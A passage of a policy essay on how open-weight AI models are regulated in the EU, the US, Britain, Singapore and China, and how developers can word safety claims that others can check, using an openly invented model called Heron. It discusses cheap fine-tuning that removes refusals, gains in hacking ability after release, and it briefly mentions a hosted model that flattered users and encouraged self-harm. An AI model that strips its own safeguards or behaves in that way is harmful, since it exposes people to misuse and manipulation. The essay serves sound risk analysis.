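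For open weights, that second allowance comes close to a duty to test the stripped model. Somebody will almost certainly remove the refusals from published weights, and a developer can't sensibly estimate a margin for circumvention without knowing what the model does afterwards. The chapter also counts the ease of removing a model's guardrails as a source of risk, and it calls for safeguards that withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, taking account of how the developer releases the model. On any fair reading, refusal training alone wouldn't meet that standard for a dangerous open-weight model, but the chapter gives developers a lot of freedom to choose their methods.

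After release, signatories must give enough independent testers free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safety restrictions. Publishing the weights is one accepted way to provide this access. It works well for learning what a model can do, but testers may learn this only after it is too late to withdraw the model.

**Weight security.** Signatories must protect a model's weights until they publish or delete them. They set their own security goal by naming the thieves they intend to stop, and must consider both outside criminals and insiders. This resembles RAND's approach, but without fixed security levels. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. As open-weight models improve, the exemption will cover more closed models.

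The EU's AI Office receives a company's unredacted safety framework, and a report on each model before its release. The public may see much less, because a company has to publish summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can skip them for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already on the market. CSET regrets how little outside scrutiny this allows.

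The "similarly safe" rule needs careful handling when one model is open and the other is closed, because their safeguards can differ even when their scores match. Suppose both score 60% on a test of hazardous biology and refuse 99% of dangerous requests. The closed model also has filters and account bans, which the open one loses once it is downloaded, so an attacker gets much more from the open model. The Code's criteria cover known differences in safeguards as well as scores, so a developer shouldn't be able to call these two models similar, but a regulator would have to look beyond the benchmark table to notice the difference.

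### Enforcement in Europe

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

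A recall of open weights could make the developer take down its own download page and perhaps lead European hosting sites to do the same, but it could do little else. The most useful enforcement therefore happens before release, when the Commission can ask how the developer tested the model.

The signatories of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, along with OpenAI, Mistral AI and IBM, which have all published open-weight models. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, which announced in 2025 that it wouldn't sign, isn't on the list. Neither are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Thinking Machines, though the Commission notes that new signatures can take time to appear. Any unlisted company that supplies a systemic-risk model in the EU still has to obey the Act, but customers can't assume that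 its testing followed the Code.

The rules also largely fail to cover people who remove safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model becomes the supplier of a new one if the change uses more than about a third of the original training computation. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, a third is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens, far more than it takes to remove refusals, would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹, roughly 500,000 times fewer. The threshold is a sensible way to identify companies that have effectively built a new model, but it doesn't help identify changes in safety, which can be large even when the computation is tiny.

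### State laws in the United States

In the absence of a federal law, California was the first state to act. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does about the risk, and how it secures unreleased weights against theft or tampering by outsiders or its own staff. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

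SB 53 doesn't require a company to test its model without safeguards or to reach any particular level of security. A company could comply by accurately describing modest security and then providing it. The law still helps people judge safety claims, because a company can no longer keep its approach secret or quietly abandon it. For example, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers, which is the kind of detail a reader would look for in a company's published description.

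The threshold is ten times the EU's. By the estimate above, even the largest Llama 3 model would fall below it, as would many other models with downloadable weights. The revenue test could also leave out a young company whose model is as capable as a larger rival's.

SB 53 doesn't count the risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general AI model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot. This comes close to measuring marginal risk against a fixed baseline of what people can do without AI, so it avoids the problem of small increases in risk that add up across releases.

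The second is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose a company covered by the law publishes a model's weights and announces that the model's refusals prevent anyone from using it to make weapons. That statement could be hard to defend if the company's own tests had shown that cheap fine-tuning removes the refusals. Nobody knows yet how a court would treat such a case, but the company would be safer reporting the refusal rate as a measure of the model's default behaviour.

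New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. From January 2027, it will require large developers to publish a safety framework that covers weight security and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Under both states' laws, a developer that publishes its model's weights has the same duties as one that doesn't, and neither law makes developers responsible for every later change to their models.

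### Proposals in Congress

Illinois lawmakers have passed a frontier-model bill too, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the prospect of differing state laws has increased interest in a national one. In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that combined federal transparency rules with a three-year block on certain state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

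In July, Obernolte, with Trahan and four other members, introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes a published framework, much like California's, that would cover risk thresholds, the security of model weights, and decisions about release and internal use. The main difference is that a federal official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks, and would license independent organisations to verify them. The official would also define what counts as a "substantial" modification of a model.

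Those rules could settle the questions that the state laws leave open. For example, they could require tests with refusals removed, or count the removal of safeguards as substantial however little computation it takes, but they could also do neither. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

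Senators were discussing a stronger bill, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Negotiators wanted to require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and by mid-September they had published no text.

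A power to block releases would suit open weights better than fines or recalls, because it would apply while the developer still had the only copy. But Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough to qualify, and their strongest models are closed. An open-weight model several months behind them might not qualify, even though attackers could run it without filters. If the law replaced California's law and did not cover such models, their developers could have fewer duties than they do now.

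### Britain, Singapore and China

Britain has relied mainly on voluntary guidance and testing from AISI. Its advice on evaluating safeguards is most useful for hosted models, where a company can measure how long its filters and bans delay an attacker. For open-weight models, AISI's measurements have probably mattered more than its advice. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's warning that today's best hacking abilities may soon become available "without the same safeguards". AISI addressed the warning to people who defend computer networks, and nobody has to act on it before publishing a model.

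The 2026 Singapore Consensus, the statement of research priorities by Bengio and colleagues, makes the clearest call to test open-weight models under attack. It concludes that assessing the worst an open-weight model could do requires studying it after malicious fine-tuning, and describes this as "currently uncommon in practice". It also warns that nobody yet knows how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. Its contributors include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei, so support for the idea extends beyond companies that keep their weights private.

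The document describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and people who agree that a question deserves research may still disagree about whether the law should require an answer before release. But a developer that publishes a capable model without such a test can no longer say that experts consider the test unnecessary.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

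The ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims, yet the draft is lightest on models that anyone can modify. Exempting models that are already public makes some sense, since a licence can't recall them. The treatment of new models matters more. If a company needs even a simplified licence before publishing restricted weights for the first time, officials could ask what the model can do with its safeguards removed. But if simplified licences are granted automatically, the controls would do little about removable safeguards. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must also register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

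*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that American export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. A government can't stop a file from crossing borders, but it has a better chance of controlling the advanced chips needed to train the next model or run the largest ones at scale.

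### Whether duties would end open releases

People who want legal duties on open releases argue that because nobody can undo a release, a law that waits for evidence of harm comes too late. Bengio and colleagues add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Just Security's article argues for restricting Chinese models as well as testing them, though it acknowledges that open weights let Americans inspect a model and run it on their own hardware.

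Opponents fear that a developer can't meet such duties without keeping its weights private. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made this argument in Fortune in 2024 against SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor later vetoed. She objected that it would hold the original developer responsible for other people's misuse, which no developer can fully predict. She also thought that requiring a way to shut models down would discourage people from building on open ones, since the model they depended on might disappear. Bengio and colleagues accept that keeping some models closed could seriously hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

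Much of this disagreement depends on which duty a law imposes. A duty to keep safeguards working on every copy would end open releases of capable models, because no known method can prevent their removal. Unlimited liability for what others do with a modified version would also end them, at least for companies that want insurance. Opponents are right about rules of that kind, but they have a weaker case against a duty to test the model with its refusals removed and publish the main findings, since OpenAI did this for gpt-oss and then released the model.

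Cost is a more reasonable objection to a testing duty. OpenAI's study assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, which a university group releasing a small model couldn't afford. But removing refusals costs very little, and free software can already compare a model before and after. A law could require this basic test of every developer above a modest size, and require tests that involve expensive training in biology or hacking only for models near the frontier. The EU's computation threshold partly makes this distinction, though it probably doesn't cover models such as gpt-oss.

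A duty to withhold a model that fails the test is harder to agree on. It would end open releases of the most capable models, which researchers and businesses most want, though not open releases in general. Its benefit also depends on what other countries do. If the United States blocked an American company's model while an equally capable Chinese one stayed available, the block would do little to hinder criminals, and it would deprive American researchers of a model they had more reason to trust.

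## Wording a claim so that it can be checked

Until laws specify what developers must test, customers and regulators depend largely on what developers choose to claim. How useful a claim the same test results support can depend on how the model is released, so a developer has to know its release plan before it can describe the model's safety.

### One model under three release plans

Suppose a company has finished a model called Heron 2.1 and wants to make a claim about criminals using it to break into corporate networks. All figures for Heron are invented.

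| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Declined 980 of 1,000 direct requests for help with hacking (98%) |
| Score with refusals removed | Solved 232 of 400 hacking tasks (58%); the company had decided in advance that 50% would be worrying |
| Best public model, also with refusals removed | Solved 220 of the same 400 tasks (55%) on 1 December 2026 |
| Weight security | SL3, so a criminal group with $1 million would probably fail to steal the weights |

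The company can't claim under any of the three plans that Heron lacks the dangerous capability, because Heron's 58% is above the score the company called worrying. If Heron had scored 20%, the company could have made that claim under all three, and the choice of plan would have mattered much less.

**Hosted only.** The strongest claim the figures support is:

> Heron 2.1 declined 98% of direct requests for help with hacking. Someone who got past its refusals could get dangerous help. We expect our security to stop criminal groups with up to $1 million from stealing the weights, but we don't expect it to stop state agencies.

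The company tested Heron only with direct requests, so it doesn't know how often a reworded or repeated request would succeed. Before claiming that "criminals can't use Heron to attack networks," it would have to measure how long skilled testers need to get past the refusals, filters and account bans together.

**Hosted with a fine-tuning API.** The company now has to separate its own version from its customers' versions:

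> Customers can train Heron 2.1 but can't download it. The 98% refusal rate applies only to the version we supply. With its refusals trained away, the model solved 58% of our hacking tasks. We have not measured how often our filters would stop a customer from using such a version.

The company hasn't tested the custom versions of Heron, and even harmless training data can weaken refusals, so it can't support the claim that every custom version keeps Heron's safety training.

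**Open weights.** Here the claim rests on the comparison:

> With its refusals removed, Heron 2.1 solved 58% of our hacking tasks. The best model that anyone could download on 1 December 2026 solved 55% under the same conditions. The difference is within the margin of error.

"Publishing Heron adds no risk" goes too far. If the two results are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is

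1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42/400 + 0.55 × 0.45/400) ≈ 7 percentage points,

so Heron could really be 10 points better than the public model. It might also be cheaper to run, which the scores wouldn't reveal. The refusal rate and the security level have dropped out of the claim, because an attacker with the weights can remove the refusals and has nothing left to steal.

### What the claim has to contain

Someone outside the company should be able to repeat the test and find out whether the claim is wrong. To make this possible, the claim needs six parts. The last column shows each part for the open-weight plan, again with invented figures.

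| Part | What the developer states | Heron with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact weights, and any changes made for the test | The published file of Heron 2.1, with refusals removed |
| Harm | Who might do what to whom | A criminal breaks into a small company's network |
| Attacker | Access, budget and time | Has the weights, $5,000 and one month |
| Test and result | The tasks, the attempts allowed and the best score | 400 tasks, one attempt each, up to 10 million tokens per attempt; 58% |
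| Comparison | A named model, tested the same way, and the date | The best downloadable model on 1 December 2026; 55% |
| End | The event that ends the claim, and what happens then | Anyone with that budget gets Heron above 65%; the company retests it and publishes the result within 30 days |

A safety claim applies to one version of a model, even if later versions keep the same name. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts of a model after a material change to its training data, later training, design, tools or release method. A company that moves Heron from its own servers to a public download would need a new claim even if it hadn't changed the weights.

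A developer could describe the attacker using the four groups that Tse and colleagues distinguish: ordinary users with ready-made bypass tools, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like the developer's own. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) add time to the description in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They report that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model over a given period, because the model's absolute limit is getting harder to find.

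OpenAI's claims about gpt-oss have several of these parts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first is whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability. OpenAI concluded from a worst-case study that they could not. The second is whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI thought this unlikely because another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

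It was sensible to keep the two questions separate, because a better training method could overturn the answer to the first without affecting the second. But the second answer is hard to check. Wallace and colleagues accept that gpt-oss "may contribute net-new biorisk capabilities", which is compatible with OpenAI's answer only because an advance has to be significant to count. OpenAI could have defined "significant" with a number, such as a lead of more than five points over the best open model on any of the tests.

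Thinking Machines came closer to saying when its claim about Inkling would stop holding. Its fine-tuning study had found that, even without refusals, the model gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models did. Thinking Machines also wrote that its safety approach would have to change as its models approached the frontier, but readers still can't tell how close a model would have to be.

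### How capability grows after release

Several studies have estimated how much a model can gain after its original training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put different improvements on one scale by asking how much extra training computation would have had the same effect. If a model trained with computation C and given a new technique performs as well as one trained with C′ without it, the gain is

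G = C′/C.

Most of the techniques reviewed had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Any fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. In one case, a model with 6.7 billion parameters learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics.

Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a safety buffer by taking precautions at a lower capability than the one known to be dangerous. As a rough illustration of how large the buffer might need to be, suppose a model's score rises by 3 points whenever training computation doubles. A technique with gain G then adds 3 log₂ G points, or about 7 points for a gain of 5 and 13 for a gain of 20. A stripped model that scored 40% at release would reach about 47% with the first technique and 53% with the second. If 50% is the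 worrying score, the developer's claim would still hold after the first technique but not after the second.

The estimates of G are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of the gains applied only to particular kinds of task. Some techniques also made the model more expensive to run, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

Direct experiments on hacking support the same conclusion. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent eight processor-hours improving an agent built on an open 32-billion-parameter model, without using a stronger model or outside information. The agent could retry tasks, revise its own instructions and working methods, or train on its own successful solutions. Its score rose by more than 40% relative to its starting level, and the computing would have cost $24 at $3 per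 processor-hour. However, the tasks came from a contest for high-school students and the final test included only 36 of them, so the result is better evidence of how cheap improvement is than of how dangerous the agent became.

GLM-5.3 is a more worrying case because the tests were harder. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which people could already download in June 2026, and according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, every gain came from later training. By August, the ExploitBench score had risen from 24.4% to 54.4%. On ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing, the new model solved 130 of 869 tasks with a limit of six hours each, compared with 39 for the old one. Z.ai had trained the model on cyber tasks but says the ability still developed "faster than we expected". Few attackers have Z.ai's data and computing power, and OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss in hacking achieved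 much less. But a safety buffer added to GLM-5.2's June score would have needed to be about 30 percentage points on ExploitBench to cover the gain Z.ai's own staff made in two months.

AI agents may also reduce the expertise that such training takes. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours on one processor to improve small base models on their own. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of using software functions, while Google's own finished version scored 67%. The agents' models were weaker overall than the official ones, so for now agents do best with a single narrow target, which may be all an attacker needs.

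Sometimes an attacker can do more with a model just by paying for more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of the longest hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long each task would take a skilled person. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. As tokens get cheaper, more people can afford the higher limit. This is why Heron's claim states how many tokens each attempt could use.

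In AISI's tests, however, scores on health advice levelled off within the usual budgets, probably because a model can't check its own advice the way it can check whether a program runs. Older models also gained less from larger budgets than newer ones did. Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still determines most of what anyone can achieve. They agree that it remains important, but reply that cheap improvements let more people reach a dangerous level even if the highest level stays the same. A claim that a weak model can't do something may therefore stay true for years, while a strong model that narrowly passes its test could fail it within months.

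### How comparisons go out of date

A claim that a model adds little to what is already available will probably stay true after release, because the model will add even less as better public models appear. But the developer can't reuse the old comparison for its next model.

The baseline can also fall if it includes a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after the government lifted the order. If another developer had justified publishing its weights by citing what people could already get from Fable 5, that comparison would have failed for more than two weeks while the developer's own model remained available. Comparing with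 models that people have already downloaded avoids this problem.

Safeguards on the most capable hosted models can keep a dangerous capability out of reach only until open-weight models match it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. That figure measures general capability, so the gap for a particular danger may be longer or shorter. But a provider that says its filters keep a new capability away from criminals should probably expect to revisit that claim within the year, even if the filters never fail.

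### What happens when a claim ends

A provider can repair or withdraw a hosted model when problems are found in it. Casper and colleagues describe a hosted model that outside testers found, after release, to be excessively flattering and to encourage self-harm. They contrast it with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not take back.

For a model with published weights, the end of a claim mostly serves as a warning. In October 2026, about two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that the model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates. At that point a developer can still tell defenders, ask hosting sites to remove the most dangerous versions, and take the result into account before its next release. Heron's claim therefore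 promises only a new test and a published result, which the company can deliver no matter who holds the weights.

### When the results support no safety claim

If Heron had scored 75% with its refusals removed, far above the worrying score and every public model's score, the company couldn't honestly call an open release safe. It could still restrict access to the model, withhold the weights, or publish them and argue that the benefits justify the risk.

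OpenAI briefly withheld the weights of its open-weight model in July 2025, when it postponed the release for more safety testing without setting a new date. Its head of research, Aidan Clark, explained that "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder (2025). The company published the model, gpt-oss, less than four weeks later. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports worries among staff at both companies that unreleased models are too dangerous to release at all.

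Withholding a model has the advantage that the developer can release it later. Thinking Machines points out that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve. While the company withholds the model, it has to guard the weights, and researchers and businesses go without it.

A developer that restricts access to a model has to make a claim about its vetting and weight security instead of the model's behaviour. Anthropic, for example, gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing so that they could prepare their defences. Such a claim can also fail, as it did when contractors without permission were able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

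With GLM-5.3, Z.ai came closest to stating the risk and arguing from benefits. It warned about the model's hacking ability and, according to Axios, acknowledged that it couldn't control how people would use or modify the published weights. It also argued that the world needed an "open shield" as well as open attack surfaces, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights, eWeek reports.

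Some evidence for the benefit already existed. Hugging Face had used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping. But Anthropic doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in the answer, but it asks for tests of both open and closed models and opposes a ban on open weights.

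A developer that argues from benefits should make the argument as checkable as a safety claim. For the more dangerous Heron, it might write:

> With its refusals removed, Heron solves 75% of our hacking tasks, and we can't prevent its misuse. We are publishing it because we expect defenders to gain more than attackers. In six months, we will report how many flaws defenders have found and fixed with it, and every attack we know of that used it.

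The report would miss attacks that nobody traced to Heron, so a short list of attacks would be weak evidence that the company had been right. Some risks may also be too large for this kind of argument. Tse and colleagues give considerable weight to the benefits of openness, but their framework would still suspend a release if the model crossed certain limits, such as those for biological or cyber attacks, until the developer had evaluated it again.
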